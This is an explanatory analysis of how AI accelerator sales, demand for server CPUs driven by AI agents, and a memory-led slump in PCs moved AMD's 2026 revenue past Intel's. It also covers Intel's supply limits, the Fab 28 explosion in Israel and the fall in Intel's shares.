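When AMD announced the Meta agreement, its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, said it would bring in "significant double digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, according to a transcript from AMD (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reported that Su used a similar phrase and declined to be more exact. The phrase means at least $10 billion per gigawatt, and "significant" suggests more.

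The Next Platform made its own estimate. It took 500,000 to 600,000 GPUs per gigawatt, which leaves about 1.8 kilowatts for each one, including its share of the power for CPUs, networking and cooling. At an assumed average price of $35,000:

550,000 × $35,000 = $19.25 billion per gigawatt

This covers only the GPUs. Racks and networking would add to it, though AMD would receive only part of that money.

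| Value per gigawatt | 1 GW | 3 GW | 14 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, the lowest that fits AMD's statements | $10 billion | $30 billion | $140 billion |
| $19.25 billion, The Next Platform's estimate for GPUs | $19 billion | $58 billion | $270 billion |

On AMD's November 2026 call, an analyst asked whether customers would have the money and land for the roughly 3 GW of AMD equipment planned for 2027. Lisa Su replied that AMD had planned the expansion with its customers and knew which data centers the GPUs were going to.

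AMD's forecasts for 2027 provide a rough check on these values. Eastmoney reports that AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% and its server CPU revenue to double, with data centers supplying more than 80% of total revenue. If AMD meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its 2026 revenue will be about $52 billion, so the 2027 forecasts imply revenue of at least $94 billion, including at least $75 billion from data centers.

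AMD doesn't publish its server CPU revenue. It expects data center revenue to more than double in 2026, to over $33 billion, and it expects accelerators to overtake server CPUs only in the fourth quarter. CPUs therefore probably account for somewhat more than half of the year's total, perhaps $17 billion to $21 billion. If CPU revenue doubles in 2027, that leaves at least $33 billion to $41 billion for accelerators and related equipment. Over 3 GW, this is $11 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt.

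That is above AMD's minimum but well below The Next Platform's estimate. AMD's forecasts are minimums, so the actual figure could be higher. Large customers may also be paying less than $35,000 per GPU, or AMD may not record revenue from all 3 GW in 2027.

At $35,000 each, the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack cost about $2.5 million. AMD's fourth-quarter revenue forecast is $1.5 billion higher than Intel's at the midpoints, which equals the GPU sales from about 600 racks, or less than a tenth of a gigawatt of capacity.

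### When AMD's data center revenue passed Intel's

AMD's Data Center segment first outsold Intel's in the third quarter of 2024, when AMD reported $3.5 billion and Intel $3.3 billion. AMD would not have led without its Instinct accelerators, which had brought in more than $1 billion in the previous quarter.

The date depends on how Intel defines its data center segment. In early 2025 Intel divided its networking business between its data center and PC groups, which raised its data center revenue. Intel's restated figure for the third quarter of 2024 was about $4.2 billion, so AMD was still behind. The table uses the new definition throughout.

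| Quarter | AMD Data Center ($ billion) | Intel DCAI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 3.5 | about 4.2 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.9 | about 4.3 |
| Q1 2025 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Q4 2025 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | about 5.0 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Q3 2026 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

By this measure, AMD passed Intel in the third quarter of 2025 and has stayed ahead. The export limits may have delayed this by a quarter, since the estimated $700 million in sales that AMD lost would have brought it about level with Intel in the second quarter.

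Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, AMD's data center revenue grew by $4.2 billion and Intel's by $3.2 billion. Operating profit in AMD's data center segment rose from $1.1 billion to $2.9 billion, or from 25% of the segment's revenue to 34%, according to Blackwood.

AMD and Intel are both much smaller than Nvidia, whose data center revenue was $62.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026, up $11 billion from the previous quarter. That was more than seven times the $8.5 billion in revenue from AMD's data center segment in the third quarter of 2026. Less than half of that $8.5 billion came from accelerators, so Nvidia's lead in that market is at least fourteen to one, about the same as Intel's lead over AMD in total revenue in 2016.

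## Why do AI agents raise demand for server CPUs?

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks. A chatbot usually answers a question with one run of its model, while an agent runs its model many times and uses ordinary software between runs, such as search tools, databases and compilers. That software runs on CPUs, so a company that deploys agents needs more CPU capacity as well as accelerators.

### One task, step by step

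Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix an online shop that applies discounts twice.

1. A control program called the harness, which runs on a CPU, sends the request to the model, which runs on accelerators.
2. The model outputs a command, such as a search for every file that mentions discounts.
3. The harness passes the command to a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own copy of the shop's code. A CPU runs the search, and the harness adds the results to the model's next prompt.
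4. The model outputs a change to the code. A CPU applies it, rebuilds the program and runs the tests.
5. If a test fails, the harness sends the error message to the model and the cycle repeats.

The sandbox protects other systems if the model outputs a harmful command. It has to stay open for the whole task, because later commands depend on files that earlier ones changed. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the sandboxes of one common type at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek stay open for more than 17 minutes.

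The cycle can repeat hundreds of times. In a test by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Texas, a single task led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls (Swain, 2026, *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design*).

### Do agents run better on CPUs?

Some of an agent's tools run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs, but the model does the arithmetic that GPUs are built for. Some press coverage gets this wrong, such as Wheatley's claim that agents run "much more efficiently on CPUs than they can on GPUs".

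*Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) compares CPUs and GPUs on 19 tools that agents use, some of which are AI models themselves, such as speech recognizers. Eleven of them ran more than five times faster on a GPU. Document parsers, log analyzers and programs that call other companies' services gained nothing from a GPU, because they work through their steps in order or spend their time waiting for data.

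Agents therefore increase demand for CPUs without reducing demand for GPUs. Bank of America's analysts make the same point, according to 凤凰网's *代理AI时代，CPU要和GPU“1:1”？* (2026).

### The head node and the one-to-one ratio

Accelerators already needed CPUs before agents became common. In each AI server, a host CPU, or head node, schedules work for the accelerators and moves data in and out. It also often turns text into tokens before the model runs. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) puts the usual ratio for chatbots at one head-node CPU for every four to eight GPUs.

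AMD says agents are moving data centers toward one CPU per GPU, and sometimes more. Most of the additional CPUs would go into separate racks that run sandboxes and other tools, rather than next to the GPUs. For 1,000 GPUs, a data center would need 125 to 250 CPUs at the old ratios and 1,000 at the new one.

The two jobs can interfere with each other, which is one reason to separate them. In an experiment in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), a single host handled incoming text for the model while running tool calls for 128 or 256 coding agents. With some unrelated jobs added, its CPUs were 95% to 98% busy. If the host CPU falls behind, expensive accelerators have to wait for it.

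AMD sells different versions of its Venice processor, with faster cores for head nodes and more cores for sandboxes. It has also designed Helion, a rack that holds up to 144 Venice processors and no GPUs. Analysts cited in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026) expect separate CPU racks to keep GPUs busier but warn that the extra network traffic could cancel out some of the savings.

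AMD can also earn money from systems that use rival accelerators by selling the CPUs for their head nodes. Kovar reports that OpenAI chose EPYC processors as the hosts for its first custom AI chips.

There is little evidence yet that the whole industry is moving toward one CPU per GPU. *SwarmX* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent cluster for agent applications with nearly 1,000 GPUs and at least a million CPU cores. That equals more than five 192-core processors per GPU, although some of those cores may do other work. But Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) found that the number of GPUs per CPU had risen in cloud data centers that run AI models, the opposite of what AMD describes.

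The ratio is also imprecise because it counts all CPUs equally, regardless of how many cores they have. A company that replaces 64-core CPUs with the same number of 256-core ones has four times as many cores per GPU, but its ratio stays the same.

### How much CPU time do agents need?

Tools can take up much of the time an agent spends on a task. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed several kinds of agent on two computers, one with a much faster GPU. The table gives the percentage of total time that was spent on tools.

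| Agent's task | Slower GPU | Faster GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a large document collection | 81–83 | up to 89 |
| Calculating the shapes of large molecules | 85 | 88 |
| Writing and running code | 25–38 | up to 65 |
| Solving math problems with an online calculator | about 12 | about 23 |

Tools usually take a larger share of the time with the faster GPU because the model finishes sooner while the tools take about as long. If a task needs 60 seconds of model time and 40 seconds of tool time, tools account for 40% of the total. With a GPU three times as fast, model time falls to 20 seconds and the tools' share rises to 67%. Faster GPUs therefore make slow CPUs a bigger problem. The two computers also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not explain all of the difference.

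*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a lower range with three widely used agent programs, with tools taking 13% to 48% of the time. Intel employees worked on the first study and AMD employees on the second, but neither result is especially favorable to CPUs, since tools took less than half the time in many of the tests.

Time spent on tools also overstates how much CPU capacity agents use, because a tool that is waiting for a web page hardly uses the processor. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, ran recorded coding tasks on an Intel desktop chip. Not counting the model's time, raising the chip's clock speed by 120% made the typical task only 15% faster, and giving one agent four cores instead of one saved less than 5%. A single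 agent gains little from a more powerful CPU, so demand depends mainly on how many agents run at once.

A sandbox waits for the model between commands. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they had requested, so DeepSeek runs as many as 3,200 of them on one machine with about 190 cores. At that density, a million agents working at once would need about 310 machines, compared with about 21,000 if each agent had four cores to itself.

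Most operators probably fall somewhere between these two figures. DeepSeek uses its sandboxes to train and test models, so it can tolerate delays that paying customers might not. Sharing a CPU slows agents down when several need it at once. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test in which eight coding agents took 22% longer when they shared 128 cores than when each had 16 of its own. Open sandboxes also take up memory even when their CPUs are idle.

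If operators learn to share CPUs as efficiently as DeepSeek does, the number of agents could grow much faster than the number of CPUs.

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) attributes 29.1% of CPU time on Harvard's FASRC research cluster to agents, and a larger share of GPU time, 42.7%. But researchers might have run some of those jobs without agents, so not all of that CPU time is necessarily added demand.

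### Server revenue grew much faster than shipments

AMD had forecast that its server CPU sales would grow by more than 80% in the third quarter of 2026, but sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled. Revenue at Intel's Data Center and AI group (DCAI) rose 78%.

The number of chips grew far more slowly. Jon Peddie Research counted 8.13 million server CPUs from the two companies, up 23% from 6.59 million a year earlier. Mercury Research put the increase at 20%, according to Tom's Hardware.

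By Mercury's count, AMD's share of these chips rose from about 28% to 35.5%, so AMD shipped about 52% more than a year earlier, while Intel shipped about 8% more.

| | Chips shipped | Revenue | Revenue per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD server CPUs | about +52% | more than +100% | at least +30% |
| Intel DCAI | about +8% | +78% | about +65% |

Intel's 65% is especially rough because DCAI also sells custom chips. Still, most of Intel's growth clearly came from higher revenue per chip.

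A higher average price could mean that customers bought models with more cores because they wanted more computing power, or that they paid more for the same models. CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* says AMD's average price tends to rise when it sells more processors with high core counts. Jon Peddie Research credits agents with supporting both unit sales and the shift to more expensive chips, but it doesn't measure their contribution.

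AMD's revenue per server CPU appears to have risen faster in the third quarter than in the second. According to S&P Global (2026), AMD's data center GPU revenue was $2.8 billion in the second quarter, up 209%. The rest of its data center revenue, about $3.9 billion, came from server CPUs and smaller products and was roughly 70% higher than a year earlier. AMD shipped about 50% more server CPUs in that quarter, so its revenue per CPU rose by only about 13%. Shipments grew at nearly the same rate in both quarters, so price increases or more expensive models must explain most of the acceleration in revenue growth.

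### What else could explain the growth?

Higher prices during the shortage probably explain part of it. Intel couldn't make enough server chips to meet demand, and a company in that position can raise prices or fill its most profitable orders first. But if demand from agents caused the shortage, it would also have indirectly raised prices, including for customers who don't use agents.

Companies are also replacing old servers. Those bought in the 2021 boom are now about five years old, and one new machine can do the work of several. Faye (2026), in *Server consolidation gets new life as agentic AI strains CPUs*, reports that customers can replace 13 servers with one from Dell. This is likely a favorable case, since Dell sells the new machine. This kind of replacement would produce the pattern in the table, with few additional chips but much more revenue from each. AI can also be part of the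 reason companies replace servers, since doing so frees up power and space for accelerators.

Ordinary cloud services were growing before the recent acceleration. In the third quarter of 2025, cloud companies were buying record amounts of EPYC to run their own services and to rent to customers, according to CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*. Lisa Su mentioned both uses again in November 2026, alongside agents.

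AMD also grew by winning business from Intel. If AMD's market share had stayed at 28%, its shipments would have risen by about 20% instead of 52%.

Agents are a less convincing explanation for AMD's sales to ordinary businesses than for its cloud sales. An unnamed executive at an Intel partner that builds systems for businesses told CRN that these customers weren't yet building data centers for agents that need one CPU per GPU (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*), though one company's customers may not be typical. AMD's sales to businesses still more than doubled, which suggests that replacement purchases and new customers matter a great deal there. AMD gained dozens of first-time customers that quarter in fields such as banking and retail.

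Sandboxes alone are also unlikely to account for all the additional chips. AMD and Intel shipped 1.54 million more server CPUs than in the same quarter of 2025. If these CPUs averaged 64 cores and each agent had four cores to itself, they could run about 25 million agents at once, and many more if agents shared cores. This estimate excludes the work that agents create for databases and websites outside their sandboxes, which could be substantial.

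The evidence that agents raise CPU demand is strongest in the cloud, where agents and other AI work are probably the main reason demand accelerated, either directly or through the shortage. Intel's data center revenue jumped after a long decline, and neither the replacement of old servers nor ordinary cloud growth usually speeds up that quickly. Eastmoney reports that Su told analysts more than 10 million people had activated Meta's personal agent, Muse, within six weeks.

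Su called the contribution from agents significant but gave no figure, and Intel hasn't published one either. Neither company breaks down its server revenue into head nodes, sandboxes and general-purpose servers, although AMD treats these as separate markets in its product plans.

### AMD's forecast for 2030

AMD expects the world market for server CPUs to reach about $220 billion in 2030, up from about $26 billion in 2025, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD Says It Now Holds 46% of Data Centre CPU Revenue*. AMD has raised this forecast twice in 2026.

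| AMD's forecast | Growth per year | Market in 2030 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | 18% | about 60 |
| 7 May 2026 | more than 35% | more than 120 |
| 23 July 2026 | more than 50% | about 220 |

The $60 billion is calculated from the size of the 2025 market and the 18% growth rate. The latest increase added about $100 billion to the forecast in 11 weeks; GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* gives its date.

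AMD benefits from a high forecast, which makes its shares more attractive, encourages suppliers to expand, and supports its advice that customers plan for more CPUs. Dan McNamara, who announced the May forecast, runs AMD's server business. But AMD also knows much more than outsiders about what its largest customers plan to buy.

Bank of America reached a similar total in August, when it raised its forecast for 2030 from about $170 billion to more than $210 billion. It expects about $90 billion each from head nodes and separate servers for agents, and $30 billion from traditional servers. That $30 billion is about the size of the whole market in 2025, so nearly all the growth in this forecast depends on AI. The bank recommends AMD's shares and published its forecast three weeks after AMD's, so the two forecasts may not be independent.

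Reaching $220 billion would require much higher production, much higher prices or both. The 2025 market works out to an average of roughly $1,000 per server CPU. Even if that average doubled to $2,000, chipmakers would need to sell 110 million CPUs in 2030, more than three times the rate at which AMD and Intel shipped them in the third quarter of 2026.

AMD and Intel would also have to share that market with makers of Arm processors. Bank of America expects Arm chips, including those that cloud companies design for themselves, to take about 47% of server CPU revenue in 2030, with 31% going to AMD and 22% to Intel. Those shares would be worth about $65 billion to AMD and about $46 billion to Intel.

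## Why does Intel expect lower sales while demand for its server chips is rising?

Intel expects its PC sales to fall by more than its server sales will rise. Its PC group (CCPG) had revenue of $8.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Intel forecasts a 20% drop in the fourth quarter, Martin reports, which would be a drop of about $1.6 billion. The midpoint of its company-wide forecast is only $1.0 billion below third-quarter revenue, so Intel must expect its other businesses to bring in about $0.6 billion more.

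If that increase came entirely from servers, revenue in the Data Center and AI segment would rise 8%, from $7.3 billion to about $7.9 billion, after rising 16% in the previous quarter. Intel says supply is limiting its server sales, since customers want more Xeons (partly to run AI agents) than it can make.

Spending on AI data centers has increased demand for Xeons, but it has also weakened the PC market because those data centers need memory chips too.

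### How AI data centers made PCs more expensive

Every PC needs DRAM, the working memory that holds data for running programs. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply. They also sell it to AI data centers, which use it in ordinary servers and inside accelerators as high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

A gigabyte of HBM takes roughly three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of PC memory. AMD's Helios rack contains about 31,000 GB of HBM, so one rack uses capacity that could have made the memory for almost 6,000 laptops with 16 GB each. Building more memory factories takes years.

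Memory prices have risen steeply as a result. TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026) links to a forecast that they would rise another 40% to 50% in the third quarter. Two such quarters would roughly double the price. Some forecasters expect no significant relief until 2028.

When memory prices rise, cheap computers go up in price by a larger percentage than expensive ones. Suppose a $500 laptop contains $50 of memory and a $1,500 laptop contains $100. If memory prices triple and the manufacturer passes on only the extra cost, the cheaper laptop goes up by 20%, to $600, and the more expensive one by 13%, to $1,700.

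PC shipments fell 22.4% from a year earlier to 55.4 million in the third quarter by Gartner's preliminary count, and 21% to 57 million by Counterpoint Research's, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026). Gartner blamed memory and storage costs, scarce components and a lack of affordable models. It said shipments were back at the level of early 2023, when PC makers were still selling stock left over from the pandemic.

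The market had weakened quickly. Counterpoint measured a fall in shipments of only 4% in the second quarter, according to *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance* (Wheatley, 2026), but it expects a 27% fall in the fourth. If shipments were flat in the first quarter and all four quarters had equal weight, they would be down about 13% for the year. Intel forecasts a similar fall of about 12% in 2026, followed by another 10% in 2027.

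### Why the slump reached Intel late

PC shipments fell by more than 20% in the third quarter, but CCPG's revenue fell by only 5%. Part of the difference may come from the mix of products. If the lost sales were mostly of cheap laptops, the average price of Intel's processors would have risen, as it did in 2022.

PC makers may also have kept buying processors faster than they were selling computers. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told analysts on 29 October that customers had started to signal a slowdown only in recent weeks. He said the correction had sped up over the previous two months as PC makers cut their stocks to match weaker sales.

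When PC manufacturers cut their stocks of processors, their orders fall further than their PC sales. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 PCs a week and keeps eight weeks' worth of processors, or 800. In a 13-week quarter it orders 1,300. If its sales drop to 80 a week, it needs 1,040 processors for the quarter, and eight weeks' worth is now only 640. It can use the 160 surplus processors from its stock, so it orders 880. PC sales have fallen 20%, but orders have fallen 32%. Once the stock is at the new level, orders recover to 1,040 a quarter.

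Some of Intel's fourth-quarter decline may therefore be temporary, although Intel expects the PC slowdown to last at least through the first half of 2027. Tan said a recovery depends on the supply of memory as well as its price. A PC maker that can't get enough memory has no use for more processors, even if customers would pay for the finished PCs.

Intel had seen the risk from memory prices, which had been rising all year. But John Pitzer, its head of investor relations, said the effect "came a little sooner and deeper than we thought", according to MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026). Companies had also cut back on laptops because their IT budgets were tight.

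### What limits Intel's server supply

Tan named three obstacles to making more server chips. The first was the performance of Intel 3, the process used for most of the current Xeon 6 line. He said its yield and cycle time were improving but that he was demanding more from the team.

Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to get through the factory, typically around three months for an advanced chip. If a factory has 12,000 wafers in progress and each takes 12 weeks, it finishes 1,000 a week. If it cuts the time to 10 weeks and keeps the same number in progress, it finishes 1,200. Raising the yield from 60% to 70% would produce 17% more working chips per wafer. Together, these hypothetical improvements would raise output by 40% without a new factory.

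Intel is also short of substrates, the small boards that carry signals and power between a processor's silicon and the motherboard. Xeon 6 and its successor, Xeon 6+, use a technique called EMIB, which connects neighboring chiplets through tiny silicon bridges embedded in the substrate. EMIB requires advanced organic substrates, which Tan said were scarce across the industry.

Progress on one of these problems may not help until Intel solves the other. If Intel had enough silicon for 1.2 million processors but substrates for only 1 million, a better yield on Intel 3 would leave more chips waiting for packaging. Tan gave no figures showing which shortage is worse.

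Weak PC demand frees little capacity for the newest Xeons, because Intel makes few PC processors on Intel 3, the process it uses for those Xeons. It could free more capacity for older Xeons, which Intel makes on the same Intel 7 process as many laptop chips. But new wafers take months to become finished processors, and in October Intel lost production at one of the factories that use Intel 7.

Cloud companies seem to be more affected by the shortage than ordinary businesses. An executive at an Intel partner that builds systems for businesses told Martin that he hadn't seen the shortages Intel described. He suspected that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had secured enough chips for customers like his, whose needs are easier to predict, while the largest cloud companies would buy all the chips Intel had.

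Intel raised $20 billion by selling new shares in August 2026 and is using the money to expand capacity. Tan expects equipment spending and commitments to buy key components to rise significantly over the next several quarters, so most of the benefit will come after the fourth quarter.

### The explosion in Israel

The third obstacle was an explosion on 14 October at Fab 28, Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat, southern Israel. It killed two workers and seriously injured a third. The Jerusalem Post's *Second intelligence factory worker declared dead after suspected gas cylinder explosion* reports that it happened while a truck was transferring nitrogen to the factory's tanks. Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026) reports instead that the neck of a gas cylinder exploded as workers unloaded it from a truck.

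Fab 28 makes 10 nm-class chips, including Alder Lake and Raptor Lake laptop processors and two older Xeon generations, Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids. Capacity for Intel 7, the process used to make these processors, was already short before the accident, according to *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast* (Hsiao, 2026).

The factory was still closed when Intel reported its results about two weeks later. David Zinsner, the chief financial officer, expected production to restart by the end of that week but didn't guarantee it. Intel was checking which unfinished wafers it could still use. Wafers can spoil if they wait too long between certain steps, for instance because exposed metal reacts with air.

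Zinsner gave a preliminary estimate that the shutdown would reduce fourth-quarter revenue by about $300 million. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million* puts the total at about $600 million, including the first quarter of 2027, and reports that the losses are in server processors. Intel may have had enough laptop chips to cover the gap because PC demand was weak.

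Intel hasn't published the number of chips it lost, but the revenue allows a rough estimate. The average server CPU sold for about $1,000 in 2025. Intel's data center revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about $1,400 per server CPU shipped, though that revenue includes some custom chips. At prices in that range, $300 million equals roughly 215,000 to 300,000 processors, or 4% to 6% of what Intel ships in a quarter. The number would be higher if the older Xeons sell for less.

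The shutdown lowers Intel's expected gross profit by about $430 million, more than the roughly $300 million of lost revenue, probably because a closed factory still has costs and Intel may have to discard some wafers. Globes reports that the shutdown lowers Intel's fourth-quarter gross margin forecast by two percentage points. Without it, the midpoint of Intel's forecast would have been about $15.8 billion of revenue at a 40% margin, for a gross profit of $6.32 billion. The actual forecast of $15.5 billion at 38% gives $5.89 billion.

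Xinhua reports that Intel expects its GAAP gross margin to fall from 43% to 37.1%, so the explosion accounts for about a third of the decline. Lower PC sales probably explain much of the rest, since Intel must spread the cost of its factories over fewer chips.

Intel's revenue forecast would be lower than AMD's even without the explosion, because adding $300 million to Intel's midpoint would still leave it $1.2 billion below AMD's.

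### Why the PC slump hurts AMD less

AMD depends less on PCs than Intel does. The table shows what would happen if each company's PC revenue fell 20% from its third-quarter level. AMD hasn't forecast such a fall. Intel's figures include a small amount of revenue from chips for robots and similar machines.

| | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| PC revenue, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Share of total revenue | 49% | 22% |
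| Revenue lost in a 20% fall ($ billion) | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss as a share of total revenue | 10% | 4% |

AMD's PC revenue was also still growing in the third quarter, while Intel's was already falling.

TSMC makes AMD's most important chips, so Intel 3's yield and the closure of Fab 28 don't affect AMD's supply. The standard version of AMD's Turin server processor uses the same 4 nm core chiplets as its Ryzen 9000 desktop processors, so AMD can put more of them into server processors when desktop sales weaken. It can't do this with most of its laptop chips, which combine the CPU and graphics in one piece of silicon.

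But AMD was short of chips in the third quarter too, and the memory shortage makes the HBM in its accelerators more expensive.

AMD's weakest business is Gaming, where third-quarter revenue fell 40%, or about $0.5 billion, to $0.77 billion. Graphics cards and consoles also need memory, so the shortage can raise their prices and limit production. But another 40% fall in the fourth quarter would reduce AMD's revenue by only about $0.3 billion, while the company expects its total revenue to grow by $3.6 billion.

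AMD doesn't expect the PC market to recover soon either. It is planning for unit shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, similar to the 10% drop Intel forecasts.

### How far did Intel miss expectations?

Reports differ on what analysts had expected for Intel's fourth-quarter revenue. Martin gave their average estimate as $15.61 billion, less than 1% above the midpoint of Intel's forecast, but most other reports put it at about $17 billion. MarketWatch and EconoTimes both quote an average of $17.1 billion, from the data providers FactSet and LSEG respectively. A second EconoTimes article, *Intel Forecasts Fourth-Quarter EPS Below Consensus After Q3 Beat* (2026), gives $17.018 billion.

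The higher figure is almost certainly right, since FactSet and LSEG compile their averages separately. The midpoint of Intel's forecast was therefore about $1.6 billion, or 9%, below expectations. Globes appears to have confused the analysts' estimate with company guidance when it calls $17 billion Intel's "original forecast".

Analysts had expected Intel to report $17.1 billion, about $0.9 billion more than the $16.2 billion that LSEG's average showed for AMD before AMD gave its forecast. The incorrect figure of $15.61 billion would imply that they already expected Intel to fall behind. AMD became likely to overtake Intel only when Intel published its forecast on 29 October, and AMD's forecast five days later widened the gap.

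Intel's profit forecast was further from expectations than its revenue forecast. It expects adjusted earnings of 25 cents a share, 42% below the 43 cents analysts had predicted, partly because its factory costs don't fall in proportion to its sales.

### The fall in Intel's shares

Intel's shares closed at $65.76 on 30 October, down almost 29% in a day. Some reports give a fall of more than 30%, but the shares were down that much only during trading. Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026) puts the largest drop that day at 30.3%. TechSpot cites closing prices since 1973 that show only one worse day for Intel, in July 1974.

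The fall cut Intel's market value by roughly $140 billion. The US government's stake of about 10% lost around $12 billion in value, although its shares were still worth more than three times what it had paid for them in 2025.

Investors were already nervous about AI spending when Intel issued its forecast. Demand for server CPUs had helped Intel's shares nearly quadruple between January and late June, to a record close of $140.94 on 22 June. By the time Intel reported its results, the shares had fallen about 35% from that peak, based on prices in Dow Jones' *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease* (2026). Even after falling again on 30 October, they were up about 78% for the year.

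Analysts disagreed about how much the PC slump mattered for Intel's longer-term prospects. Jefferies thought it was a good sign that Intel had lowered expectations because of PCs rather than its data center business, but expected Intel to keep losing market share through 2027. Morgan Stanley also expected Intel to lose share, to companies that don't have to pay for their own factories, and didn't find the stock attractive even at the lower price. Four other firms, including Bank of America, downgraded the stock to neutral that day.

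AMD's shares fell more than 9% that morning, four days before it published its own forecast.

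## How much of the crossover comes from AI data-center demand?

AI accelerators account for about 70% of the shift in revenue that would put AMD ahead of Intel, and the fall in Intel's PC sales accounts for most of the rest. Demand for server CPUs has raised both companies' revenue by similar amounts, so it affects the gap between them less than it affects either company's revenue.

These shares are estimates. AMD doesn't publish its accelerator revenue, and the fourth quarter of 2026 isn't over, so the calculations rely on forecasts.

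### AMD's growth over the past year

AMD's revenue rose by $4.13 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The table divides the increase among AMD's businesses, in billions of dollars. The figures come mainly from AMD's release for the 2025 quarter and Blackwood's account of the 2026 quarter.

| AMD business | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 4.34 | 8.55 | +4.21 |
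| Client | 2.75 | 2.95 | +0.20 |
| Gaming | 1.30 | 0.77 | −0.53 |
| Embedded | 0.86 | 1.11 | +0.25 |
| Total | 9.25 | 13.38 | +4.13 |

AMD's Data Center revenue grew slightly more in dollars than the company's total revenue. Combined revenue from the other businesses fell slightly from a year earlier because Gaming declined by more than Client and Embedded grew.

AMD's growth has depended this heavily on data centers only since early 2026. In 2025, revenue from its other businesses rose 36.3%, compared with 32.2% for Data Center, according to The Next Platform's *AMD Finally Makes More Money On GPUs Than CPUs In A Quarter* (2026). Those businesses supplied more than half of that year's growth, helped by record Ryzen sales and a recovery in console chips. Export limits held back accelerator sales. The next table shows how quickly this changed, comparing each quarter with the same quarter a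 year earlier, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Growth in AMD's total revenue | Growth in Data Center revenue | Data Center's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 58% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 75% |
| Q2 2026 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 90% |
| Q3 2026 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 102% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 6.7 | about 6.8 | about 102% |

AMD's statements imply fourth-quarter Data Center revenue of at least $12.2 billion, though the company hasn't published a dollar forecast for the segment. According to Eastmoney's account of its call, AMD expects the segment's revenue to more than double in 2026, to over $33.3 billion. The segment brought in about $21.0 billion in the first three quarters.

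If AMD's total revenue is $17 billion, its other businesses would bring in at most $4.8 billion, the amount they brought in during the third quarter. AMD's two forecasts are therefore consistent if those businesses stay about level. If PC sales weaken, AMD would need more than $12.2 billion from data centers to reach $17 billion.

### How much of that comes from accelerators?

AMD only hints at how its Data Center revenue divides between accelerators and server CPUs. On its first-quarter 2026 earnings call, the company forecast server CPU growth of more than 70% for the following quarter, but said only that its data center AI business had grown by "a significant double-digit percentage".

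AMD expects accelerators to overtake server CPUs in the fourth quarter, so they must bring in at least half of the segment's revenue:

$12.2 billion ÷ 2 = $6.1 billion

The segment also includes smaller products, such as network cards. If AMD counts about $0.2 billion of these separately from its AI business, the minimum falls to $6.0 billion.

The same statement means that accelerators had not yet overtaken server CPUs in the third quarter, so they brought in less than half of $8.55 billion, or at most $4.3 billion. AMD's forecast therefore requires accelerator revenue to rise by at least $1.8 billion in one quarter, about half of the $3.6 billion increase it expects overall.

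The growth of AMD's server CPU revenue provides a check on that maximum. The Next Platform estimates that EPYC server CPUs brought in about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and $2.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. GamesBeat reports that AMD set a record for server CPU revenue in every quarter from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 should therefore lie between those two estimates. Sales more than doubled by the third quarter of 2026, so server CPUs must have brought in at least $4.0 billion to $5.0 billion that quarter, leaving at most $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion for accelerators and smaller products.

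Accelerators also grew more slowly than server CPUs in that quarter, when Helios had only just begun shipping. If CPU revenue more than doubled and the segment as a whole grew 97%, the rest of the segment must have grown by less than 97%.

### What do outside estimates show?

Several outside estimates are available for comparison. They use the same hints from AMD, so they aren't fully independent of the calculation above.

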